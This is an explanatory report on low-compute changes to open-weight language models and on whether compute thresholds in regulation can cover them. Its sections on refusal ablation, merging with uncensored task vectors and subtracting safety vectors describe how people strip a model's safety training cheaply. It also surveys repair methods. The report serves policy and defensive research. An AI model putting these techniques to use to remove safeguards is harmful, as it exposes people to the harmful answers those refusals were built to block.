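# Model changes that use almost no training compute: merging, refusal ablation, weight editing and quantization

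## What are these changes, and how little computation do they take?

A large language model is stored as a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it responds to text. Its developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running large amounts of text through it and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and change the model, which is then called an open-weight model.

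People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. A person who has the weights can also change a model with almost no training, by averaging its weights with another model's, removing the internal signal behind its refusals, overwriting a fact it has stored, or rounding its numbers so that it fits on a smaller machine. If that person publishes the result, someone has to decide whether the original developer, the modifier, or nobody is responsible for it. Legislators and regulators have mostly based the answer on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

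### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part (often "MLP"), which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this as

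h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l),

where h(l) is the vector after layer l, a(l) is what attention adds and m(l) is what the feed-forward part adds. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The values that flow through the model while it processes a particular text are its activations. They differ from one prompt to the next, while the weights stay the same. Because layers add to the stream, what one layer writes stays available to the later ones unless something cancels it. That is one reason why researchers can look for a fact or a tendency as a direction in the stream and then interfere with it.

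A forward pass runs text through all the model's layers to get a prediction. Training adds a backward pass, which works back from the prediction error to calculate the gradient. The gradient shows which way to adjust each weight to make the error smaller. Training repeats both passes many times, and the computation required grows with the size of the model and the amount of text.

Developers train models in stages. Pre-training on trillions of tokens gives a model its general abilities. Fine-tuning on smaller, carefully chosen data then shapes how it uses them, including whether it follows instructions, what tone it takes, and which requests it declines. This report uses "safety training" for the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pre-training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos,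 2025) examined three model families in which fine-tuning used less than 10 percent of the training compute. People who modify models on a small budget often train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model when loaded with it, and leave the original weights alone.

### Four changes that skip most of the training

Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. In the simplest case, the models share an architecture, and each weight in the new model is the average of the weights at the same position in the originals.

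Refusal ablation removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that in each of 13 open chat models, one direction in the residual stream separates the requests the model refuses from those it answers. Refusal ablation changes the weights so that no layer can write along this direction. People who publish such models call the technique "abliteration".

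Knowledge editing changes a small set of a model's weights so that it outputs a different fact. Meng and colleagues illustrate their method, ROME, by editing a model to output that Seattle's Space Needle is in Paris. They search for a vector at one middle layer that makes the model complete a sentence about the landmark's location with "Paris". They then change a single weight matrix so that the landmark's name produces that vector.

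Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which can determine whether a person is able to run it. People who quantize a model usually hope its behaviour will stay the same.

None of these changes involves running new data through the model thousands of times and updating all the weights. Averaging and plain rounding need no text, though some quantization methods run a small sample through the model to decide how to round. Refusal ablation needs forward passes on example requests, but no gradients and no examples of harmful answers. Knowledge editing is a borderline case because it uses gradients, with up to 20 steps in ROME and 25 in the experiments in *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026). But those steps only search for one vector, and a formula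 then gives the weight change directly.

### Counting the operations

The usual estimate for training a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A forward pass uses each weight about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, because it has to calculate how the error depends on the activations as well as on the weights. The appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, accordingly multiplies the forward-pass compute by three, which gives about 6 FLOP per weight per token for training. Running a finished model takes only the forward pass, so it needs about 2. *Meta-rater* (2025) gives both formulas. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) calculates that running 1.56 billion tokens through a 70-billion-parameter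 model takes 2.18 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1.4 × 10^11 per token, which matches the lower figure.

The formula is an approximation. The GPT-3 calculation leaves out the attention operation, which is typically less than 10 percent of the total. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token, *UberWeb* (2026) counts only the active weights. The formula is close for ordinary dense models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's largest Llama 3 model, and the formula gives 3.6 × 10^25 (6 × 405 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend the same formula to developers.

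The 70-billion-parameter model that Meta (2024) released in April 2024 is a useful example because Meta published both its size and the number of tokens it was trained on, a little over 15 trillion. Pre-training it therefore took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's indicative test, a modifier becomes the new provider, with a developer's duties, when the change uses more than a third of the original training compute, which for this model is about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

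A weighted average of two such models takes two multiplications and one addition per weight, or 2.1 × 10^11 operations. Plain rounding takes slightly less, with roughly one scaling and one rounding step per weight. Estimating a refusal direction from 512 prompts of 50 tokens each takes one forward pass over 25,600 tokens, which is 2 × (7 × 10^10) × 25,600, or 3.6 × 10^15 FLOP. A small conventional fine-tune on 10 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP.

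The compute used by a knowledge edit is easier to estimate from measured time. The second method in the Commission's guidelines multiplies the number of processors by the seconds of use, the peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. For an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre processor, the guidelines assume a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and 50 percent use. *MetaKE* (2026) reports that MEMIT, a successor to ROME, took 688 seconds to make 100 edits to a Llama 3 model on one A100. By the guidelines' method, that is about 10^15 FLOP per edit. The memory use suggests that the model was the 8-billion-parameter version, and scaling up to 70 billion parameters gives about 9 × 10^15 FLOP per edit.

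| Operation on a 70-billion-parameter model | FLOP | Orders of magnitude below the one-third mark | Notional time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pre-training | 6.3 × 10^24 | 0.5 above | 1,300 years |
| One third of pre-training | 2.1 × 10^24 | 0 | 440 years |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^18 | 5.7 | 8 hours |
| One knowledge edit | 9 × 10^15 | 8.4 | 1 minute |
| Estimating a refusal direction | 3.6 × 10^15 | 8.8 | 24 seconds |
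| Averaging two models | 2.1 × 10^11 | 13.0 | about a millisecond |
| Rounding every weight | 1.4 × 10^11 | 13.2 | about a millisecond |

The times are calculated only from the FLOP column and the Commission's assumed speed. A model of this size does not fit in the memory of one A100 at 16 bits, and when merging two models, reading the files from disk takes far longer than the arithmetic.

Some of the estimates in the table are too low. The figure for the refusal direction, for example, counts only one pass over the prompts. Arditi and colleagues used 320 prompts, fewer than in the example, but they also ran the model again to test each of many candidate directions. They put the whole cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. If an A100 rents for as little as a dollar an hour, $5 buys about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly six orders of magnitude short of the one-third mark. Rewriting the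 weights afterward adds only a few operations per weight.

Timings for knowledge edits also vary. *O-Edit* (2024) reports about 2.5 hours for 1,500 edits on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, or six seconds each, which is close to the MEMIT figure. Yang and colleagues needed about two seconds per edit with AlphaEdit, a newer method, on a different processor. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports 15 to 20 seconds for ROME and MEMIT. These timings differ by about one order of magnitude, while the compute for editing and training differs by about eight.

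The larger omission is preparation. Before the first edit, these methods collect statistics on how the model processes ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs as little else as possible. For AlphaEdit on an 8-billion-parameter model, this took Yang and colleagues 10.8 hours. Converted at the A100 rate and scaled up to 70 billion parameters, that is about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, which is more than the small fine-tune in the table and thousands of times the computation of an edit, but still more than four orders of magnitude below the one-third mark. The same statistics serve for every later edit to that model, and the method that Yang and colleagues propose cuts the preparation to under 18 minutes.

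Reaching that threshold would take as much compute as training the 70-billion-parameter model on another five trillion tokens, or running it forward, without training, over 15 trillion. The Commission also lets developers estimate training compute to within 30 percent, which in this example is a margin of 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Every change in the table, including the fine-tune, uses less compute than this margin of error for the original model.

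### Why regulators count compute at all

Pistillo and Villalobos describe scaling laws as the "bedrock" of the compute thresholds that regulators use. Scaling laws are regular relationships that researchers have found between the resources used to train a model and how well it performs. They are steady enough for developers to plan around. Before training its largest Llama 3 models, Meta used scaling laws to predict how well they would do on tasks such as writing code. If more compute generally means a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more damage, then the number of operations used in training gives a rough first indication of which models deserve attention.

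Compute also has practical advantages over the alternatives. The Commission considered it infeasible to list the capabilities that make a model general-purpose. It chose training compute partly because this measure combines model size and amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers can calculate the number before training begins, so a threshold can prompt an audit in advance. A threshold also spares small firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and that compliance costs them little compared with the training itself.

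Hardly anyone claims that training compute is a precise measure. The Commission itself calls it an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that compute is an even less direct guide to risk, because capabilities are themselves an imperfect guide. The computer scientist Sara Hooker has questioned how well compute tracks risk and warned that thresholds may soon be out of date. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler accept that some of the challenges she identifies are real but argue that her criticism overlooks what the thresholds are for. They argue, as does *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, that compute should be used to pick out models for closer scrutiny, not to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

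Much of this debate concerns capability. Pistillo and Villalobos, for instance, examine four ways around the thresholds: fine-tuning, reusing an existing model to train a new one, enlarging a model, and using more compute when the model runs. They focus on these because all four yield more capability for less training compute. They recommend that American rules count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because around that level it begins to raise general performance measurably, by about 2 percent.

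The changes in the table pose a different problem. Someone who downloads a 70-billion-parameter model gets for free a capability that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training to produce. Refusal ablation and knowledge edits change how the model uses that capability, such as whether it refuses a request or what it states as fact. Scaling laws relate compute to performance, so they give no reason to expect that a large change in behavior will need a lot of compute. If a modifier can make such a change with less than a millionth of the compute that the one-third test requires, can a compute-based rule apply to the modifier at all? If not, what else in the law could?

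## What does merging models do?

A merged model is usually the same size as one of the models that went into it and takes the same compute to run. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to explain why the merged model works, because a network's weights depend on one another in complicated ways, and averaging two good sets of weights could easily produce a bad one.

### Why averaging can work

Averaging the weights of two networks that behave identically can produce a network that behaves differently. Suppose a tiny network has two internal units. Each unit multiplies the input by a weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network then multiplies each unit's output by a second weight and adds the two products. If the input weights are 1 and −1 and the output weights are also 1 and −1, the network returns whatever number it receives. The first unit handles positive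 inputs such as 3, and the second handles negative inputs such as −3. Another network has the same units in the opposite order, so its input and output weights are both −1 and 1, and it also returns its input. But averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the merged network returns 0 for every input.

Nothing makes two models that start training from different random weights put the same feature in the same place. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, note that anyone merging models with different bases has to match up their neurons first. Fine-tuned versions of the same base mostly avoid the problem, because they start with the same arrangement of units and each weight moves only slightly. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, compared two fine-tuned versions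 of a small Gemma model with their base. In every layer, the cosine similarity between the fine-tuned weights and the base weights was above 0.9998, where 1 means that the two point in exactly the same direction.

Researchers often picture a model's possible weight settings as a landscape, where the height of each point is the loss, the prediction error that training reduces. Versions of one base model usually settle in the same valley, so the points between them also have low loss, while independently trained models settle in different valleys with high ground between them. Results from Hitit and colleagues fit this picture. Most of the methods they tested kept the merged weights close to the base and did little harm. Two methods moved the weights several times further from the base, and their merges got steadily worse as more models were added.

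The landscape explains why a merged model still works, but not why it should combine abilities. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) offers a partial explanation. Adding two sets of fine-tuning changes to a base model produces a model whose internal features are approximately the sum of the features each set would produce alone. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 150 papers in *From Parameters to Behaviors* and concluded that some combinations collapse and that current theory cannot predict which merges will succeed.

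### The merging rules

The simplest rule is a weighted average. For two models A and B, each weight in the merged model is

merged = α × A + (1 − α) × B,

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The other common rule uses task vectors. A task vector τ is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base, and the rule adds one or more of them to the base:

τ = fine-tuned − base

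merged = base + λ × (τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

The number λ sets the strength of the changes. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced this rule. With one task vector and λ = 1, the rule gives the fine-tuned model, and with two task vectors and λ = 1/2, it gives the average of the two fine-tuned models. The paper also subtracts task vectors, which matters for safety training and is covered in a section below.

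Suppose a base model has only four weights, and two people have fine-tuned it, one on maths and one on code.

| Model | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Maths model | 1.4 | 2.0 | −0.7 | 0.6 |
| Code model | 1.2 | 2.6 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Plain average | 1.3 | 2.3 | −1.1 | 0.55 |
| Task vectors added, λ = 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
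| TIES, λ = 1 | 1.4 | 2.6 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| DARE, one possible draw, λ = 1/2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | −0.7 | 0.6 |

Only the code model changed weight 2, by +0.6, and the plain average keeps half of that change. An average of five models would keep only a fifth. Adding the task vectors at full strength keeps the whole change, but it overshoots on weight 1, which both models changed in the same direction. The models changed weight 3 in opposite directions, so their changes partly cancel.

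*TIES-Merging* (2023) treats the cancelling as interference and tries to remove it. The method resets each model's smallest changes to zero, on the assumption that they are mostly noise. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and averages only those with the same sign as the total. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) gives the full formula. In the example, TIES keeps the larger half of each model's changes. The two models' changes to weight 3 have opposite signs and the code model's is larger, so TIES discards the maths model's change.

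DARE, from *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), drops changes at random and enlarges the rest. If it drops half of them, it doubles the others, so each weight's expected change stays the same. In the draw shown in the table, the maths model keeps its changes to weights 3 and 4 and the code model keeps its changes to weights 1 and 2. With four weights the result depends a lot on chance, but with billions the randomness averages out. The paper found that the model's internal representations stayed more than 0.95 similar to the originals even with 90 percent of the changes dropped, and that leaving out the enlargement usually made results worse. Dropping changes also leaves fewer weights that both models have changed.

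Spherical interpolation, or SLERP, follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The straight-line midpoint between two vectors of length 1 at right angles has a length of only about 0.7, while the midpoint of the arc still has length 1. Fine-tuned versions of one base point in almost the same direction, so the difference hardly matters for them. In the experiments by Choudhary and colleagues, SLERP and the plain average gave nearly identical models.

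Most people who merge models use a toolkit, and the best known is mergekit. It loads the source models, matches their weights by name and combines them using the chosen rule, as *LLMTailor* (2026) describes. It works only with the weight files and does no training.

### Averaging as a routine step

*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) made averaging models' weights popular. Researchers commonly fine-tune a model several times with different settings, keep the version that does best on held-out data and discard the rest. The paper proposed averaging the weights of these versions instead. The averaged model was often better than the best single version and took no more compute to run. One image classifier made this way reached 90.94 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, which was a record at the time.

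Developers of language models now do something similar within a single training run. They average the most recent checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, to smooth out random fluctuations. The released base model of A.X K2 is an average of the last six pre-training checkpoints, taken about 1.6 billion tokens apart, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Nvidia's final base model for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) is a merge over a window of 500 billion tokens, out of 25 trillion in total. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists its 32-billion-parameter model as a "soup" at the stage after pre-training. A model that seems to come from one ordinary training run may therefore already be a merge.

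The gains from this kind of averaging are often small. By the end of Nemotron's training, the merged and unmerged checkpoints scored about the same. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), the developers tried several averages, found none that was better across the board, and kept their single checkpoint.

### Does merging create new abilities?

A more ambitious use of merging is to combine models with different specialties. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Takuya Akiba and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI merged a Japanese language model with two English-language maths models, each with 7 billion parameters. They used TIES together with DARE and let an evolutionary algorithm choose the settings. They made 1,000 merges this way and kept the one that scored best on a set of problems separate from the final test.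 On that test, 250 maths problems in Japanese that required answers in Japanese, the merged model solved about 52 percent, compared with 30 percent for the best of the three original models.

This is the most striking gain in the early literature, and much of it is due to the choice of test. The maths models could do the maths but were poor at answering in Japanese, and the Japanese model had the opposite problem. The merged model combined skills its parents already had to do something none of them did well. The search also took little compute. If each of the 1,000 trials had produced half a million tokens of answers, the whole search would have taken about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly as much as a small fine-tune of a 70-billion-parameter model.

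Most people who merge models start with less carefully matched models. Hitit and colleagues took four base models from the Llama and Qwen families and 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random selections of two to 12 versions by six methods and tested the results on 16 standard benchmarks. Only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions beat their base on average score. Adding the task vectors of six or more versions beat the base in every trial, but the gain was about one percentage point even with all 12. TIES gained less than a fifth of a point on average, and the two methods that changed the weights most lost two to five points with 12 versions. For three of the four bases, the larger merges also beat the best single version they included. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which had one unusually strong fine-tuned version, no merge size did so on average.

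Merging more models brings diminishing returns. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* that the gain falls roughly in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of models merged.

*FusionEval* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a newer benchmark for tracking individual skills through a merge. It uses five experts trained from each of three base models, one each for maths, code, science, following instructions and using external tools. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after adding the five task vectors together.

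| Test | Expert in that skill | Best of the other four experts | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (AIME 2025) | 67.9 | 57.9 | 68.1 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench v5) | 47.3 | 28.5 | 56.6 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 52.9 | 46.7 | 55.4 |
| Instructions (IFEval) | 84.6 | 68.6 | 74.5 |
| Tool use (BFCL v3) | 67.5 | 29.8 | 31.5 |

The merged model is nine points better on code than any of its parents, but barely better on tool use than experts that had no training in it. The most likely explanation for the gain in code is that the maths, code and science experts all learned to reason at length, so their changes reinforce one another. When Cai and colleagues merged experts one at a time, adding the science expert improved maths. The loss of tool use appeared with nearly every merging method that involved no further training, and they found no single property of the weights that explained it.

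How well merging works also depends on the base model. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama, all six merges tested scored below the matching expert on every benchmark, and the best kept only 57 percent of the experts' performance on average. The method that preserved tool use on Qwen3 was distillation, which trains a model to imitate the experts. It took 10 to 13 hours of training, while adding task vectors took 37 seconds on the 4-billion-parameter model.

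*Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from averaging two expert models to make the released 35-billion-parameter model. The merged model beat both parents on two benchmarks, scored between them on a third and fell slightly behind the better parent on a fourth. The paper describes merging as "a capability-balancing step rather than a uniform improvement".

On this evidence, merging mostly recombines what the parents have. It can raise a shared skill beyond any parent's level, by nine points in the best case above, and it can let one model use two skills together. None of these experiments produced an ability absent from every parent. The parents' capabilities are therefore a fairly good guide to the most a merge can do, allowing for some gain in shared skills. Limits on behaviour are harder to infer from the parents, because a merge can combine one parent's skills with another's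 tendency to answer harmful requests.

### Losing safety by accident

In a 2024 paper subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", Hasan Hammoud and colleagues merged models that had sound safety training with one that did not, and the merged model was less safe. The merge passed on the unsafe model's skills and its bad habits together, because a merging rule that uses only the weights cannot distinguish them.

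Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined the effect more systematically in *When Skills Meet Safety*. They took three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and added either a maths task vector or a task vector from an "uncensored" version with its refusals removed. Using four merging methods and five strengths, they produced 120 merged models. They gave each one 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only when two automated judges agreed.

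Before merging, the Qwen model gave harmful answers to 20 percent of the requests, the Llama model to 17 percent and the Mistral model to 48 percent. Adding the uncensored task vector at a strength of 0.6 raised these rates to 46, 31 and 59 percent, so even a partial contribution from one parent is enough to increase harmful answers. The rates were higher still at full strength, where the formula returns the uncensored model itself. The choice of merging method changed the rates by at most 3.5 percentage points, so the increase comes from the uncensored model, and a more sophisticated merging method does not prevent it.

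The maths task vector was made without harmful content, and its effect on safety depended on the base model. The harmful-answer rate fell on Qwen and Llama, though Ma and colleagues attribute most of the drop to how the judges scored requests about copyrighted text. On Mistral, which had weaker safety training, the maths merges were about as unsafe as the uncensored ones. Adding another harmless task vector, for general instruction-following, raised Qwen's rate from 20 to 28 percent.

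Tests with fixed requests can also miss safety weaknesses. When Ma and colleagues used an automated search for wordings that get past refusals, it succeeded about three times as often on the Qwen maths merges as on the Llama ones, although the two had looked similarly safe on fixed requests. Most of that weakness was already in Qwen before the merge.

Merging a safety-trained model with its own base model may reduce its safety only up to a limit. Developers often publish both versions, and some people merge them to recover qualities that the safety training weakened. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested these merges on two model families. Scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed almost flat, between 60 and 62 percent for Qwen. The paper argues that the public base is therefore a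 "safety floor" and that the merge adds no new risk. The flat knowledge scores support the view that merging does not create dangerous abilities, but the argument applies only to merges between a model and its own base, not to merges that include a third model.

A merge can also damage safety when both parents had safety training. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a 1-billion-parameter model to grade how harmful a medical request is on a four-level scale, and another to refuse requests that disguise their purpose. Before merging, the first graded 77 percent of requests correctly and the second refused 88 percent of the disguised attacks. After an equal merge by any of four methods, the model still refused 81 to 85 percent of attacks but graded at most 13 percent of requests correctly, which is worse than guessing. The refusal task vector was four to five times larger than the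 grading one in each layer and overwhelmed it, though the two did not conflict in direction.

They then retrained the refusal model on the same amount of data as the grading model, which made its changes much smaller. Grading accuracy was still at or below 10.5 percent for three of the methods. With the fourth, DARE combined with TIES, it rose to 20 percent, but refusals dropped to 29 percent. These results come from one small model and one pair of skills, so they show that the failure can happen but not how common it is.

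Several methods try to preserve safety training during a merge. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues) mixes the changes that specialist training and safety training made to the same base model, and reports that the result is safer than the specialist and keeps its usefulness. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compares a fine-tuned model with a safe one layer by layer, and merges in the safe layer only where the fine-tuned one has drifted from safe behaviour.

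Ma and colleagues remove the harmful part of a task vector before merging. They compare a model with an uncensored version of itself to find the directions in the weights that carry refusals, then delete the part of any new task vector that lies along them. These directions contained about 99 percent of the uncensored task vector but only about 0.1 percent of the maths and code vectors. Filtering cut the harmful-answer rate of the uncensored merge from 46 to 18 percent on Qwen and from 31 to 18 percent on Llama, and scores on school-level maths problems hardly changed.

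The filter works only on the kind of change it was built from. Ma and colleagues tried a Qwen model whose makers had removed its refusals by further training rather than by editing the weights. Merging it in raised the harmful-answer rate from 20 to 47 percent, and the filter lowered it only to 45 percent. The model's task vector hardly overlapped with the refusal directions, so someone screening models for this overlap before merging would have judged it harmless.

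## Can safety training be subtracted or added back as a vector?

Ma and colleagues built their filter from the difference between a model and an uncensored version of itself. Fine-tuning a model often removes its safety training, even when the data is harmless, and other researchers restore it by adding such a difference back. This takes seconds and needs no further training, but subtracting the difference can also remove a model's safety training.

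### One vector, two signs

A safety vector δ is the weights of an aligned model (one with safety training) minus the weights of its unaligned counterpart:

δ = aligned − unaligned

new model = θ + γ × δ

Here θ stands for the weights of the model being changed, and γ sets the strength. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the unaligned model and 0.53 in the aligned one, so its entry in δ is 0.03. A company fine-tunes the aligned model on legal documents, and the weight changes to 0.51. Adding half of δ moves it to 0.525, and subtracting half moves it to 0.495. Adding all of δ to the unaligned model gives exactly the aligned one, and subtracting it again restores the unaligned one.

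Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, use this to describe a repair they call RESTA. They treat fine-tuning as the change its makers wanted plus an unwanted step of size λ against the safety vector:

damaged model = intended model − λ × δ

repaired model = intended model − (λ − γ) × δ

If γ equals λ, the repair is complete. A smaller γ leaves some of the damage, and a larger one makes the model more cautious than it was originally. Nobody knows λ in advance, so whoever makes the repair has to find a good γ by testing.

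A short calculation shows why this might work. Let r be some measure of behaviour, such as how strongly a model tends to refuse harmful requests. If δ is small, then

r(θ + γδ) ≈ r(θ) + γ × (∇r · δ),

where ∇r is the gradient of r with respect to the weights. Reversing the sign of γ reverses the change in behaviour. Fine-tuning does usually move the weights only a little, which is also why merging works. The approximation gets worse as the step gets larger, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that components added in this way can interact to produce behaviour that the linear picture does not predict.

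The same formula implies that the idea should fail when δ also changes other abilities, such as skill at maths or fluency in Chinese. These have gradients too, so adding or subtracting safety will change them as well. The usual way to compute δ makes this problem more likely, because developers train for helpfulness, conversational style and refusals together, and the difference between a published chat model and its base contains all of them.

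Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore compute δ from a different counterpart, which they make by fine-tuning the aligned model on 100 harmful questions with answers. This removes the model's refusals, and they expect it to stay otherwise helpful. *LSSF* (2026) disputes that, finding that the weight change from harmful fine-tuning has one part that reverses safety and another that lowers general performance. *EnchTable* (2025) describes plain vector arithmetic as unstable and constrains the harmful fine-tuning to obtain a purer vector.

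### Toxicity and chat behaviour

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* is an early test of subtraction, on a 2019 model without safety training. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, which raised the share of its outputs that a classifier rated toxic from 4.8 to 57 percent. They then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, and the share fell to 0.8 percent. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size left both measures unchanged from the original model. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, the conventional alternative, did slightly worse, with 1.8 percent toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2.

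The result does not fully carry over to a larger model. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction could not make Llama 2 7B less toxic without harming its reasoning and general knowledge, because the toxicity vector shares components with other abilities. Subtracting only the part of the toxicity vector not shared with seven unrelated task vectors worked better.

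Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, tried to move a whole set of chat behaviours into another language. They continued pre-training the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Traditional Chinese text, then added the chat vector, which is the weight difference between Meta's English-centred chat model and its base. They compared this with fine-tuning the Chinese model on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and answers. On Chinese prompts about insults, 13.5 percent of replies were unsafe with the chat vector and 66 percent with fine-tuning. For crime, the rates were 8 and 37.5 percent. Fine-tuning first and then adding the vector lowered the rates to 7.5 percent for insults and 2.5 percent for crime.

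The evidence is mixed on whether adding a chat vector harms a model's other abilities. A smaller 7-billion-parameter version kept its English far better with the chat vector than with fine-tuning (GPT-4 graded it 7.0 versus 1.6 out of 10). Huang and colleagues also report that the model kept its knowledge, since its score on a Chinese exam benchmark went from 25.9 to 26.9 percent. But guessing on the four-option questions would score about 25 percent, so the test could hardly have detected a loss.

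The vector also shifted replies toward English. When Huang and colleagues added it to Chinese-LLaMA, a model that other developers had adapted to Chinese, only 21 percent of the replies to safety prompts were in Chinese. When they added it at half strength, nearly all the replies were in Chinese, but the safety gains mostly disappeared.

### Repairing fine-tuned models

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their repair on Llama 2 7B Chat after fine-tuning it for five purposes: following instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, writing code and solving maths problems. They added the safety vector at half strength each time. The repair also worked on harmful questions from test sets they had not used to build the vector, but it was weaker in other languages. On Vietnamese versions of the questions, models fine-tuned with adapters gave harmful answers 54 percent of the time before the repair and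 27 percent after it, compared with 10 percent for the original chat model.

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu et al., 2024) uses the difference between aligned and unaligned weights to filter a LoRA adapter. In each layer, it compares the adapter's change with the part of that change that lies along the alignment difference, and keeps only that part if the two are too dissimilar. With adapters trained only on harmful examples, the filtered Llama 2 scored almost the same as the original on both safety and conversation. This probably means the filter cancelled most of what the adapter had learned. A harder test used adapters trained on 1,000 harmless dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. Changing about 11 percent of Llama 2's adapter layers removed most of the harm and kept nearly all of the summarising skill. Llama 3 needed changes to about 35 percent.

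*Safety Arithmetic* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024) defines a harm vector as the weights of a harmfully fine-tuned model minus those of the aligned one. This is the safety vector with its sign reversed, so subtracting it is the same as Bhardwaj's addition. In the paper's tests, subtracting the whole vector helped models that had lost safety but not models that still had it. On WizardMath, a maths model, it cut the success rate of harmful requests from 80 to 51 percent, but on Llama 2 7B Chat the rate rose from 20 to 22 percent. Subtracting only the largest tenth of the changes lowered the Llama rate to 13 percent, and using more of the vector than that noticeably reduced the model's general knowledge. The complete method also adds a steering vector while the model runs.

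The table gives the share of harmful requests that models complied with in the main repair tests. The studies used different questions and judges, so the rows are not comparable.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After repair | Cost in ordinary capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj and colleagues, Llama 2 7B, adapters | 2.2% | 33.6% | 13.2% | Task scores down 2.4% on average |
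| Bhardwaj and colleagues, Llama 2 7B, all weights trained | 2.2% | 22.2% | 4.7% | Task scores down 0.5% on average |
| Hsu and colleagues, Llama 2 7B, summaries | 3.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% | Summary score 50.7 to 49.8 |
| Hsu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B, summaries | 6.4% | 20.6% | 10.3% | Summary score 49.4 to 49.0 |
| Hazra and colleagues, WizardMath 7B, complete method | – | 79.6% | 37.7% | Maths score 82.0 to 81.0 |
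| Seth and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 13.0% | 42.5% | 28.0% | Medical exam 50.6 to 50.0 |

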